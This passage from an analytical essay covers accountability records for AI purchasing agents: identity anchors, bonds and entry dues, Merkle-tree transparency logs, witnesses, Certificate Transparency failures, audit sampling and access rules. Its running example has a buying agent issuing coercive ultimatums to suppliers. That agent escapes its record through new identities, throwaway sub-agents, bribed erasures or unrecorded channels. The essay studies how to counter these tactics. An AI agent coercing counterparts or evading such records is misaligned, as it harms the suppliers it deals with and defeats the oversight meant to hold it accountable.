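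The bond could be smaller if its holder acted on every recorded ultimatum, because the number of suppliers who read the record would no longer matter. With q at 0.77 and r at 0.7, which also multiply to 0.54, a bond of 80 would be enough. But an agent can forfeit its bond only once, so deterring it from threatening all 20 suppliers at once, for a gain of 2,000, would take a bond of about 1,950. A bond therefore has to grow with the amount of business an agent does.

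Somebody also has to decide when to confiscate a bond. Friedman and Resnick prefer a plain entry fee because it needs no central authority to judge behaviour. However, honest newcomers never get the fee back.

### Why honest newcomers end up paying

Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects alone gains 2, and its partner loses 1. Each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Players can see the full history of every name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

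In the model, if names are permanent, players can punish a cheat by defecting against it in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. A cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer if players can change names freely. Veterans can still deter cheating by sometimes defecting against a newcomer that cooperates.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. Cheating gains a player 1. The cheater has a 0.9 chance of still being in the market next round, when it returns as a newcomer. Nine times out of ten it then meets a veteran and loses 2 if the veteran collects dues. Otherwise it meets another newcomer and misses the chance to collect 1 in dues itself. If veterans always collected, the expected loss would be 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.71, so collecting about 58% of the time is enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

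These dues reduce the market's output by α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, about 5% in this case. The loss falls to 0.5% if 1% of players leave each round and rises to 11% if 20% do. Firms that create agents for a single job and then delete them would push the loss in an agent market towards the higher figure.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement does noticeably better than charging every newcomer dues. A rule that looks fairer, charging dues only after somebody has cheated, would still charge newcomers nearly always, because in a large market somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round. Any stable arrangement has to leave veterans well enough off that none of them wants to start again under a new identity, and the least wasteful way to do that is to move value from newcomers to veterans.

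Charging new customers a higher price wastes less than limiting them to small trades at first. The supplier keeps the extra money, whereas with small trades both sides lose deals they would have profited from. Early online traders of cards for the game Magic also put the burden on newcomers. The newcomer mailed their card first and trusted the veteran to send the other.

Entry charges work less well when participants differ in wealth. In one of the paper's examples, rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. Only a fee above 100 would deter a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, but a poor player can earn no more than about 10 in its whole time in the market, so it would stay out. A $135,000 bond has the same problem, because the manufacturer would hardly notice it and a two-person workshop probably couldn't raise it.

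### What the record can be tied to

Dues and fees become unnecessary if nobody can get a second name. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, blame failures of accountability online on disposable identities, not on anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person so that each gets exactly one virtual persona. There is no obvious way to decide what counts as one AI agent, since its owner can copy it, update it or split it into many.

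| Record tied to | What it tells a supplier | How the manufacturer could escape |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic key | The same key holder is back | Create another key, or buy one with a good history |
| A model version | How this software tends to behave | Update the model or change supplier |
| A running instance | What happened in one session | Start another session, or send a sub-agent |
| A deployer | Which company runs the agent | Open an account with another deployer |
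| A legal person | Who answers for the agent | Set up a shell company |

Many designs start with a cryptographic key because it is easy to check. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), another Internet-Draft, would give every agent a key pair. At the draft's simplest level, a developer's own machine creates the pair without any server. A supplier can check that a message came from the same key as last week's, but it can't tell whether the sender used a different key the week before.

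Blockchain identities are just as easy to multiply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists creating accounts without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 530,266 registrations in the ERC-8004 agent registries across 16 blockchains. Most reviewers in those registries already look like false identities.

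ERC-8004 identities are also tokens that an owner can transfer, so a firm with a bad record could buy a well-rated one. But in a model by the economist Steven Tadelis, cited by Friedman and Resnick, owners who can privately sell a name when they leave have a reason to behave well to the end. Suppliers that trust an identity still need to know when its owner changes.

Two agents can also end up with the same identifier if identifiers are short. Fane builds an agent's identifier from the first eight hexadecimal characters of a hash of its public key, which allows about 4.3 billion values. With about 77,000 agents, there is an even chance that at least two share an identifier, and with as many agents as ERC-8004 has registered, about 33 pairs would. A record should therefore file entries under the full key.

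**Model versions.** Suppose the manufacturer's agent runs on a language model version that thousands of other firms use under different instructions. Filing the ultimatum under the model would damage their reputations as well, and the manufacturer could escape the entry by moving to the next release. Fane's draft lets an agent state its model family but forbids using that field for security decisions because nobody verifies it.

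**Running instances.** In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifying each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. An ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as past incidents or safety certificates. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an airline can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. But an aircraft flies for decades, whereas under their definition even regenerating a chatbot's response creates a new instance. An investigator could use such an ID to find out which session sent the ultimatum, but a later supplier would see a new instance with a clean history.

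Under the proposal, an ID can link to incidents at several levels, including the instance, the user, one version of a system or all its versions. User-level records would restrain the manufacturer, but Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest attaching user identifiers only where the stakes are high.

Sub-agents need similar links. The buying agent could create a second agent, have it deliver the ultimatum and then shut it down. If the second agent's ID pointed to the first, suppliers could trace the threat back to the buying agent. This works only if something outside the agent creates the link, because the manufacturer could otherwise leave it out. A supplier must also be able to check that nobody has forged the ID or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. A digital signature on the ID prevents forgery, but preventing reuse of a genuine ID also requires binding it to each message.

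A deployer, an organisation that runs AI systems for users, knows its paying customers and could give each one a lasting identifier. But *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which may mean nothing outside the system that issued them, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. If one supplier knows the buyer as customer 4471 and another knows it as account B-19, they can't combine their entries until someone maps both to a global identifier. The buyer could also change deployers, or run the software on its own computers and have no deployer.

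**Legal persons.** The most durable identity to tie a record to is the company or person the agent acts for. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe identity binding, in which somebody checks a legal identity and links it to the agent or its actions, much as vehicle registries link cars to drivers. Binding also gives the threatened supplier someone to sue. The identity need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties.

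Shell companies are the weak point, because in many countries registering a company costs far less than the 100 that the ultimatum earns. Suppliers would have to carry entries over to any company with the same owners, which requires reliable ownership data that many registries lack. A manufacturer of physical goods is easier to follow than an agent that buys only data or computing, because the manufacturer's new subsidiary will probably want brackets delivered to the same factory.

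The best arrangement probably uses several of these anchors together. The key would prove who signed a message, the instance ID would show which session sent it, and the reputation would belong to the company. Chan and colleagues describe something close to this in their infrastructure paper, with an agent ID that holds certificates and links to the responsible party. They warn that such IDs help only if other parties recognise them. Fane notes that other Internet-Drafts already use the abbreviation AIP, so designers are still competing over the basic format.

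### What an agent's credentials would show

For agents that deal across organisations, the highest level in Fane's draft uses an identifier document that names a controller, which in the draft's example is a company called Acme. Suppliers could file entries under the controller, so that replacing the agent or its key wouldn't clear the record. The protection this gives is limited by how well the registry checks who Acme is.

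The draft also gives each agent a trust score, but the score would do little about whitewashing. Age and history make up 5% of it, consistency with past behaviour 3% and ratings from people 2%. An agent that scored zero on all three could still reach 90% with full marks on the other factors, such as valid signatures, uptime and security. No factor directly measures how an agent treats its counterparts. The action success rate counts completed actions, so a successful ultimatum might raise the score.

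### Limiting the loss instead of scoring the agent

Another approach accepts that false identities are easy to create and limits how much money they can take. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that does this in markets anyone can join. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it knows. A payment to a stranger goes through only if chains of these relationships have enough unused trust to cover it.

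Suppose honest agents have extended a total of 20 in trust to a group of fraudsters. The fraudsters can add thousands of identities and declare trust of 1,000 between them, but every payment into the group still has to use part of the 20, so the honest agents' combined loss at any one time can't exceed 20. The system reserves the trust that each payment uses. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust becomes available again and the buyer extends more to the seller directly. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost.

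A new seller needs somebody to trust it first. It can pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of trust from one of a few agents that the system's founders chose, so a seller that pays $10 can put at most $10 of buyers' money at risk at the start. Because the fee grows with the harm a newcomer could do, the system avoids a large fixed fee that would keep poor newcomers out. A patient fraudster can still trade honestly until buyers trust it with $500, then take it all at once.

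Zhang and colleagues tested the design with up to 10,000 false identities. The possible loss stayed the same however many were used, but two policies that added up positive feedback authorised 10,000 times as much with 10,000 identities as with one. A common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents to process on Ethereum.

Honest buyers lose some trade in return. In a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 test payments were larger than the network could carry by any route. With the most generous routing limits, half of the payments went through. Almost all went through on a simulated network with 8,192 agents and more connections, so the method may work better in a mature market than in a new one.

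The guarantee caps the loss at any one moment, but not the total over a year. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the system treats the payment as neutral and releases the trust, so the seller can cheat again. The guarantee also requires the founding agents to be honest. A malicious buyer can file false complaints that destroy trust between honest agents, although the system ties that damage to what the buyer has paid them.

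AgentValve protects buyers from sellers that take the money and don't deliver, so it wouldn't stop the manufacturer, which pays its bills. Suppliers could use the same idea by limiting how much they sell to a new customer. If q × r is 0.54 and a new name costs $50,000, the agent's expected cost of having to replace its name is $27,000. Forcing a 20% discount on orders of $100,000 would gain it only $20,000, so an ultimatum wouldn't be worthwhile. A customer whose orders had grown to $500,000 would gain $100,000, but under a new name it would have to go back to small orders.

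Friedman and Resnick consider this kind of slow start wasteful, and each supplier would be tempted to drop the limit and take the larger order before a competitor did.

### Anonymity and the advantage of being established

A permanent identity makes a record effective, but it also links activities that people may have good reason to keep separate. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses. Companies have similar worries on a smaller scale, since a rival that could follow a company's purchases across many markets might work out what that company plans to launch.

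Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which an issuer checks who each person is and gives them only one pseudonym for each area of activity. Cryptography can prevent even the issuer from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. The designer has to decide how wide each area should be. If metals and plastics are separate areas, the manufacturer could threaten its metal suppliers without its plastics suppliers learning of it. A single area for all purchasing would let the plastics suppliers learn of the threats, but it would also reveal everything the manufacturer buys under one name.

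The scheme also creates a monopoly, because competing issuers would have to share lists of who already has a pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to issue them and auditing the winner. They admit that someone could collect several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's real identities, and that a company could do the same with its subsidiaries.

Nearly every substitute for verified identity favours established firms. These firms collect newcomers' dues, so they have a reason to keep those dues high even after whitewashing stops being a problem. Large firms can post bonds more easily, and in AgentValve the founders decide who is first given trust to pass on to others. Verifying companies and their owners would let suppliers offer newcomers normal terms from the first deal. This is probably the cheaper solution for the manufacturer and its suppliers, which already know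 one another's legal names.

Some agents in open markets will have no ID. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues recommends that they keep access to services, perhaps with limits on how fast they can make financial transactions. A firm with a bad record could then drop its ID and accept slower transactions. The limit would deter this only if the delay hurt the firm more than its bad record did, and it would delay every honest user who prefers to stay anonymous just as much.

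## Making the log hard to alter or trim

A manufacturer that can't drop its name may try to change the record under that name. It could persuade the operator to delete Monday's ultimatum, or keep anyone from submitting that entry. Cryptography makes deletions easy to detect but offers much less protection against entries that nobody submits.

### A log of eight entries, worked by hand

A transparency log is an append-only list designed so that readers can detect any later change to an entry. The operator regularly signs a short summary of the whole list, which is the root of a Merkle tree. To compute the root, the operator hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash remains.

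Real logs use the SHA-256 hash function, which outputs 32 bytes, but a toy rule is enough to show the structure. The rule combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. Suppose a log holds eight entries, the fifth is the buying agent's ultimatum, and the bottom row shows their hashes.

| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Root | 74 |
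| Entries 1–4 and 5–8 | 61, 91 |
| Entries 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | 93, 82, 14, 49 |
| Single entries 1 to 8 | 17, 42, 08, 58, 63, 25, 71, 36 |

The hash for entries 5 and 6 is 14, the last two digits of 3 × 63 + 25 = 214. The operator signs the root, 74, together with the number of entries. If the operator later softens the wording of the ultimatum so that the entry's hash becomes 64, the hashes above it become 17, 00 and, at the root, 83. Anyone who kept the signed 74 can prove that the log has changed. With two-digit hashes, the operator could easily find a milder wording that also hashes to 63. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

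A supplier can check that the ultimatum is in the log without downloading all of it. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which contains the hashes that the supplier needs to rebuild the root. For entry 5 these are 25, 49 and 61. The supplier hashes its own copy of the ultimatum, gets 63, and calculates:

- 3 × 63 + 25 = 214, which gives 14
- 3 × 14 + 49 = 91
- 3 × 61 + 91 = 274, which gives 74

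The recomputed root matches the signed root, so the entry is in the log. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs about 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log still begins with every entry in an earlier, shorter version. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday evening. Its root then combined 61 and 14, and the last two digits of 3 × 61 + 14 = 197 gave 97. On Tuesday, with eight entries, the operator sends 61, 14 and 49. A reader can rebuild Monday's 97 from 61 and 14, and Tuesday's 74 from all three. Both roots depend on 14, so the ultimatum beneath it must still be in place.

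These measures help only if somebody checks the log. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which describes a log for looking up encryption keys, the cryptographer Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody ever restores. In this example, the manufacturer would check for false entries under its name, and the threatened supplier would check that its own report is there.

### When the operator keeps two logs

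A dishonest operator could pass all these checks by keeping two logs. It could show the threatened supplier a log that contains the ultimatum, and show the other nineteen a log in which entry 5 is a routine order. Each log would have its own signed root and correct proofs, but the suppliers would again have different information about the same buyer.

The operator could also serve the nineteen suppliers an old copy from before Monday. Valsorda notes that the first version of his monitoring tool did not check for this. It took about 15 lines of code to add a check that rejects a root if its latest outside signature is too old.

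Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated, but somebody has to see both. Independent parties called witnesses do this by checking and signing a log's roots. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness keeps the last root it signed for each log, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. A witness that has signed a root that includes the ultimatum will therefore not sign one that omits it. Suppliers protect themselves by ignoring any root that too few witnesses have signed.

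The number of signatures suppliers require determines how many witnesses the operator must corrupt to get two conflicting roots accepted. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and suppliers require 10 signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, and the operator would have to corrupt them. If suppliers required only seven signatures, the operator could show one root to seven witnesses and the other to a different seven, and get both signed without corrupting anyone.

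An existing network of 15 witness devices has custodians around the world, but a single team, Google's TrustFabric, runs it. transparency.dev therefore counts the network as one "reputational unit" and wants more independent operators, since a flaw or bad decision in that team could affect every device at once.

Suppliers also need to rely on some of the same witnesses. If the metal suppliers trust one set of witnesses and the plastics suppliers trust an entirely different set, the operator can show each group a different log and nobody will notice, a problem described in a post on the mailing list for Sigsum, another logging system. Even when suppliers share enough witnesses, those witnesses will sign a false accusation as readily as a true one, because they don't check the content of entries.

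### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and if one issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, writes on his blog that the system exposed several untrustworthy authorities, which the industry then stopped trusting.

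The logs are very large. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts the number of certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026 at 10.94 billion, citing data from the internet company Cloudflare, though the total may count a certificate again for each log that holds it. Five organisations run the logs that hold most certificates, and many logs contain more than two billion, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck. An inclusion proof from a log of that size is only about a kilobyte, but monitoring every log takes far more storage. Ayer's company keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to his blog, agwa.name.

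Site owners benefit from Certificate Transparency because browsers enforce the rule that certificates must be logged. Otherwise, as agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains, certificate authorities could leave wrongly issued certificates out of the logs. Laurie, Langley and colleagues (2015) had already written in *Certificate Transparency*, an early draft of the current standard, that they intended browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log them all.

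A web browser can block fraud by rejecting certificates without proof of logging, because a forged certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. Agent markets have no equivalent of the browser, since the buying agent's ultimatum works as soon as the supplier reads it, logged or not. A browser also loses very little by rejecting one bad certificate, whereas a supplier that depends on the manufacturer will read even an unlogged or unsigned demand.

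In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Six logs never included certificates they had signed promises to include, and four signed inconsistent roots. Only one failure came from a security compromise. Most came from poorly chosen storage or from software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them.

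agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single changed bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor recalculated the log's root from its first 65,569,149 entries, and the result didn't match the root that the operator had signed. Ayer traced the fault to one entry and tried flipping each bit of its hash in turn until the result fitted the tree. The operator confirmed that a bit had changed before it signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. It couldn't repair the log because it had already signed a root for that size, and matching that root would have required a certificate that produced the faulty hash.

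Websites were unaffected because browsers require each certificate to carry receipts from at least two logs, and they still count receipts that a log issued before it failed. An agent record would need both arrangements. Otherwise a firm could escape its bad history whenever its log failed.

Browsers accept a signed promise that the log will include a certificate within a set time, traditionally 24 hours. For an agent record, that could be too slow. In the running example, a delay of 13 deals was enough to make the ultimatum profitable, and an agent that closes a deal every hour would close 24 in a day. Newer logs usually have a limit of only a minute, according to a reply to Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026). Ayer recommends issuing no receipt until the operator has signed and stored a root that covers the entry. He estimates that this and his other recommendations,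 such as simpler storage, would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures.

### SCITT and AGTP-LOG

The IETF has turned the method into a general design called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the design and is a Proposed Standard, an official status that the Internet-Drafts on agents lack. SCITT was designed mainly for software, so that a customer can check who built a program and what tests it passed, but the log works the same way whatever its entries are about.

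The threatened supplier could use it as follows.

1. The supplier signs a statement that contains the ultimatum and names the supplier as issuer and the deal number as subject.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of rules for what the log accepts.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof.
4. Any later supplier that trusts the operator's key can check the receipt without contacting the operator.

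Each statement has a single issuer, but Birkholz and colleagues allow several issuers to use the same subject and even to contradict one another. The manufacturer could therefore file its own version of a two-party receipt under the same deal number. They also require operators to put the registration policy in the log. If an operator began to reject complaints that only one firm had signed, anyone could see the change of rule there.

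An issuer can also register only a hash of a sensitive statement. The manufacturer's prices would then stay out of the log, and whoever holds the text could still delete it if data-protection law required it. Later suppliers would have to get the text from its holder. Valsorda warns that readers can't tell a holder who has lost the text from one who refuses to show it.

Microsoft says its code-signing ledger already issues receipts that follow the SCITT standard. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which defines the interface other software would use to register statements, was still a draft in May 2026.

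*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) adapts the same tools to agents. The draft, known as AGTP-LOG, belongs to the Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed protocol for agent traffic. Under that protocol, a "governance platform" issues each agent a signed founding document, whose hash becomes the agent's permanent identifier. The platform logs when it creates an agent's identity and when it suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes the agent.

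Only the platform may submit entries. Hood presents this as the main advantage, because an agent can't forge or omit parts of its own history if somebody else writes it. But a supplier can't submit anything either. If the platform suspended the buying agent for its ultimatums, the log would include the suspension and a reason, but a platform that earns its fees from the manufacturer has little reason to suspend it. A later specification could add bargaining events to the list, but the platform would still decide which ones to file.

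Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could refuse valid entries, backdate them or show different logs to different readers. He leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. When the platform rejects an entry that breaks the format, it must note the rejection in its private records and keep the entry out of the public tree.

The draft's steps for creating an agent also look circular. The platform can log the founding document only under the agent's identifier, which is a hash of the finished document, but the document isn't finished until it contains the log's receipt for that entry. The draft expires in November 2026, and a revision could fix this by leaving the receipt out of the hash.

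### What hardware attestation adds

A transparency log shows that an entry hasn't changed since the operator added it. Hardware attestation can help show which software produced the entry. Birkholz and colleagues quote a definition from NIST, the American standards agency, in which a device signs measurements held securely in hardware and the requester checks the signature. A measurement is typically a hash of the program the device has loaded.

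Suppose an industry body approves a version of the buying agent's software that files every final demand in the log before sending it to a supplier. The chip in the manufacturer's server would sign the hash of the program the server was running, and a supplier could compare that hash with the approved version's. If they matched, the supplier would have good reason to think the agent had filed its demand, without relying on the manufacturer's word. Birkholz and colleagues also list trusted hardware among the ways to protect a log against its own operator.

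Someone has to review the approved program, and the supplier has to trust the chip's maker. The witness devices that transparency.dev describes partly address this with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and check that it produces the same program. But attestation covers only the machine that does the signing. The manufacturer could run the approved agent for ordinary orders and send its ultimatums from another computer, or have a purchasing manager make them by phone.

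### Entries that never reach the log

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that nobody has removed one since an earlier root. Neither shows that an entry should have been recorded. Birkholz and colleagues mention data structures that can also prove that an entry is absent. But readers would expect no entry if the buyer had never made an ultimatum, so the proof would count in the manufacturer's favour.

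In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, the economist Harry Pei studies a market where players choose what goes on their records. Very many players meet in random pairs, and each deal produces a signal, such as a review, that reflects what a player did. The player can erase the signal before it enters the record. Later partners see the remaining signals but not their dates, and they can't tell how many deals the player has made. Each round, newcomers replace some of the players. Pei proves that if one action is always best for a player in the present deal, as cheating is in the prisoner's dilemma, players who stay in the market long enough almost always take it.

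A player that erases every new signal keeps the record it already has, so on average its prospects never get worse. Others therefore can't punish it for cheating and can only reward it for cooperating. Each time the player cooperates, its prospects have to improve enough to make up for what it gives up by cooperating. Its prospects can't rise above the best possible payoff, so cooperation is worthwhile only a limited number of times.

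Let U be the difference between the best and worst payoffs from one deal, c the smallest cost of cooperating, and d the value of the next deal relative to this one. Pei's proof implies that a player will cooperate, on average, at most

(U/c) × d/(1 − d)

times in its life. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, a lone cheat earns 1.5 and its victim loses 0.5. Then U is 2 and c is 0.5. With d at 0.95, the limit is 4 × 19, or 76. If players make 1,000 deals on average, they cooperate in at most 7.6% of them, and if they make 10,000, in at most 0.76%.

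A Merkle tree doesn't stop players in Pei's model from erasing signals before the log receives them. Similarly, sellers on review sites sometimes pay customers to withdraw complaints. Pei cites a 2015 study of eBay in which only 0.07% of reviews were negative, although a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied.

Some of Pei's assumptions fit the buying agent better than others. Erasing a record has to cost little or nothing, and the manufacturer could probably manage that cheaply by returning $5,000 of its $100,000 discount to a supplier that agrees not to file a report. Pei's players never meet the same partner twice, which suits an open market for data or computing but not a manufacturer with 20 regular suppliers, because a threatened supplier will remember what happened even if the log doesn't show it. The result also weakens if players are extremely patient compared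 with how long they expect to stay in the game. At intermediate lifespans, some cooperation can survive when cheating gains more against a cooperator than against another cheat.

A designer can most easily remove the assumption that the number of deals is hidden. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* notes that the argument fails if readers can see that a signal is missing or when each one arrived, because erasing a signal then no longer restores the earlier record. Pei suggests that platforms show only the last six months of ratings, so that an agent has to keep earning good ones. Showing the last 50 ratings wouldn't work, since an agent could keep the same 50 forever by erasing every later one.

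The protocol could require the buying agent to number the deals it signs consecutively. If the log held deals 46 and 48 but not 47, readers would ask about the missing one. The manufacturer could still keep a second series of numbers for the deals it wanted to hide, and only a counterpart with a receipt from that series could reveal that it existed.

### Checking the log against counterparts' receipts

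Suppliers' own copies of signed receipts are therefore the best evidence of what is missing. An auditor could choose some of the manufacturer's dealings at random, ask the suppliers for their receipts, and look for each one in the log. If a share m of the dealings is missing and the auditor checks n receipts, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If 1% of dealings are missing from the log, checking 300 randomly chosen receipts against it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing dealing. This chance hardly depends on the total number of dealings, so 300 receipts work about as well for a million dealings as for 10,000.

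| Share of dealings missing | Chance that 300 receipts reveal a gap | Receipts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |

The method detects regular trimming much better than a single hidden act. If the manufacturer made 10,000 deals and hid one ultimatum, checking 300 random receipts would find it only 3% of the time. An auditor would do better to check deals where trouble is likely, such as those in which the price fell sharply or the account closed soon afterwards. If there were only 200 of those, it could check them all.

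A gap in the log doesn't show who caused it. If the supplier holds a receipt from the log itself, the operator promised to include the entry and failed, as six certificate logs did. If the supplier holds only the receipt that both firms signed, perhaps neither of them submitted it. An honest firm that loses 1% of its entries through software faults would also fail the 300-receipt test 95% of the time, so a penalty should depend on which entries are missing as well as how many.

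The 95% figure also assumes that the auditor draws each receipt independently from the full set of the manufacturer's deals. Collecting 100 receipts from each of three suppliers would be easier, but if all the gaps involve one supplier out of 20, the auditor has only a 15% chance of choosing it. The manufacturer could also dilute the sample by placing sham orders with its own shell companies and logging them all properly. Enough of these would cut the share of deals missing from the log from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of detection to 26%. Sampling the same number of deals from each established supplier would prevent this, but the auditor would have to check many small accounts.

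The suppliers' honesty matters even more, because those with incriminating receipts may be the least willing to produce them. Suppose 1% of dealings are missing from the log and two-thirds of the suppliers involved claim to have no receipt. If the auditor accepts their word, it can detect gaps in only a third of 1% of dealings, and checking 300 receipts will find one about 63% of the time. If every threatened supplier has accepted money to keep quiet, or the two sides moved the conversation to a channel that leaves no receipt, the audit will find nothing however large the sample.

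## Who may read the record, given privacy and commercial secrecy

Signed receipts and a transparency log make it hard to change the entry about Monday's ultimatum, but the entry restrains the buying agent only if other suppliers can read it. If any supplier can read it, so can the threatened supplier's rivals, the manufacturer's competitors and anyone who registers as a supplier just to read it. Whoever runs the record therefore has to decide who may read it.

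### Five levels of access

| Who may read | Effect on segmentation | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Removes it for everyone who looks | Every field, to rivals and data brokers as well as suppliers |
| Members of a marketplace or industry body | Removes it among members | Every field, to firms that often compete with one another |
| A prospective counterpart, on request | Removes it for suppliers that ask before quoting | One buyer's entries, to firms that claim to want its business |
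| Anyone, but only a score | Reduces it, since everyone sees the same score | Little directly, though a change in the score can reveal who reported |
| An arbiter or regulator | Leaves it in place among suppliers | Nothing to trading partners, everything to one office |

A public record supports joint punishment best, because each supplier knows that the others can read it too. A members-only record limits the share of suppliers that can react. If 12 of the manufacturer's 20 suppliers belong, r can't exceed 0.6. If 80% of ultimatums reach the record, q × r is then at most 0.48, below the 0.53 needed in the running example.

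Releasing records only on request keeps casual readers out, but a rival could pose as a prospective supplier. The operator could ask for the buyer's consent or for evidence of a real negotiation, such as a signed request for a quote. Buyers with clean records would have reason to consent, so suppliers could treat a refusal as a bad sign. But a supplier that depends on the buyer may not dare to ask, and no supplier would know which others had looked.

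Sharing only a score keeps the individual entries private, but an averaged score can also hide an ultimatum, as Cairn's formula nearly did. A count such as "two confirmed ultimatums in the last 100 deals" would show the ultimatums without revealing the parties or prices.

If only an arbiter can read the record, suppliers' quotes don't reflect a buyer's past ultimatums, so only the arbiter's penalties can deter the buyer. An ultimatum earns the buyer $100,000, so if 80% of ultimatums reach the arbiter, the penalty for each of those must exceed $125,000.

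An operator can also give different fields to different readers. It might publish the count, show the demand and the deadline to suppliers preparing a quote, and reserve the original messages for an arbiter. This probably suits the manufacturer's market better than any single level of disclosure, because suppliers need to know how the buyer behaves, and only an arbiter settling a dispute needs the full text.

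### Two marketplaces with separate registers

Restricted access can create the segmentation that a shared record should remove. Suppose the manufacturer buys from 12 suppliers through one marketplace, Northgate, and from eight through another, Southgate, and each operator shows its register only to its own members. Even if every ultimatum reaches the right register and every member reads it, a threat on Northgate costs the manufacturer only twelve-twentieths of the full penalty of 190, or 114, and a threat on Southgate costs it 76.

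Since a threat gains 100, the buying agent does best to be polite on Northgate and harsh on Southgate. If it split its suppliers evenly, a threat would cost 95 on either marketplace and would be worth making on both. It could also cut the cost of a Northgate threat from 114 to about 86 by shifting a quarter of its Northgate business to Southgate afterwards.

The operators could exchange entries if both file them under the same company. But a good register attracts suppliers, so neither marketplace will want to share its own with a competitor. They would give away less by sharing only the fact that a buyer has a confirmed ultimatum. Public records can also be inconsistent. Anyone can read the ERC-8004 registries, yet an agent's average score on one blockchain hardly predicted its score on another.

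### What firms want to keep secret

Firms have several distinct objections to an open record, and a designer can't meet all of them in the same way.

- Prices are the most obvious secret, and visible prices can help sellers collude. Recording the demand as a percentage or a band removes most of this problem.
- Supplier lists emerge from the parties field. A competitor that read a year of entries could learn who makes the manufacturer's parts and approach those firms.
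- Strategy shows in the deadlines and outcomes. Readers could see that the buyer usually keeps ordering after a refusal, or that a certain supplier gives in after 48 minutes.
- Personal data can enter through the records of who approved what. The purchasing manager who authorised the threat is a person, and so is a supplier who trades alone.
- A few details can identify a firm even without its name. If only one local workshop makes titanium brackets, an entry about "a titanium bracket supplier" on a given date identifies it.

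The objection about strategy is the hardest to satisfy. The next supplier wants to know whether a buyer carries out its threats, so a record that hid this would be of little use. A supplier that conceded deserves more protection, because later suppliers don't need to know which firm it was and its other customers would use the information against it.

### Why a seller may prefer privacy

A seller can have reasons for secrecy that don't involve rivals. Calzolari and Pavan (2006), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, study a buyer that deals with one seller and then another. The first seller learns something about the buyer from the contract the buyer chooses. Before the deal, the first seller can commit to passing on all, some or none of this information to the second, and it may be able to charge for it.

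Suppose many manufacturers buy brackets from one firm and later bolts from another, and that the bolts cost nothing to make. Sixty per cent of the manufacturers would pay up to 100 for their bolts, and the rest only 50. Without information about its customers, the bolt maker does best to charge 100 and sell to the 60%, which earns it an average of 60 per manufacturer. If it knew each manufacturer's limit, it would charge that amount and earn an average of 80. The information is therefore worth 20 per manufacturer.

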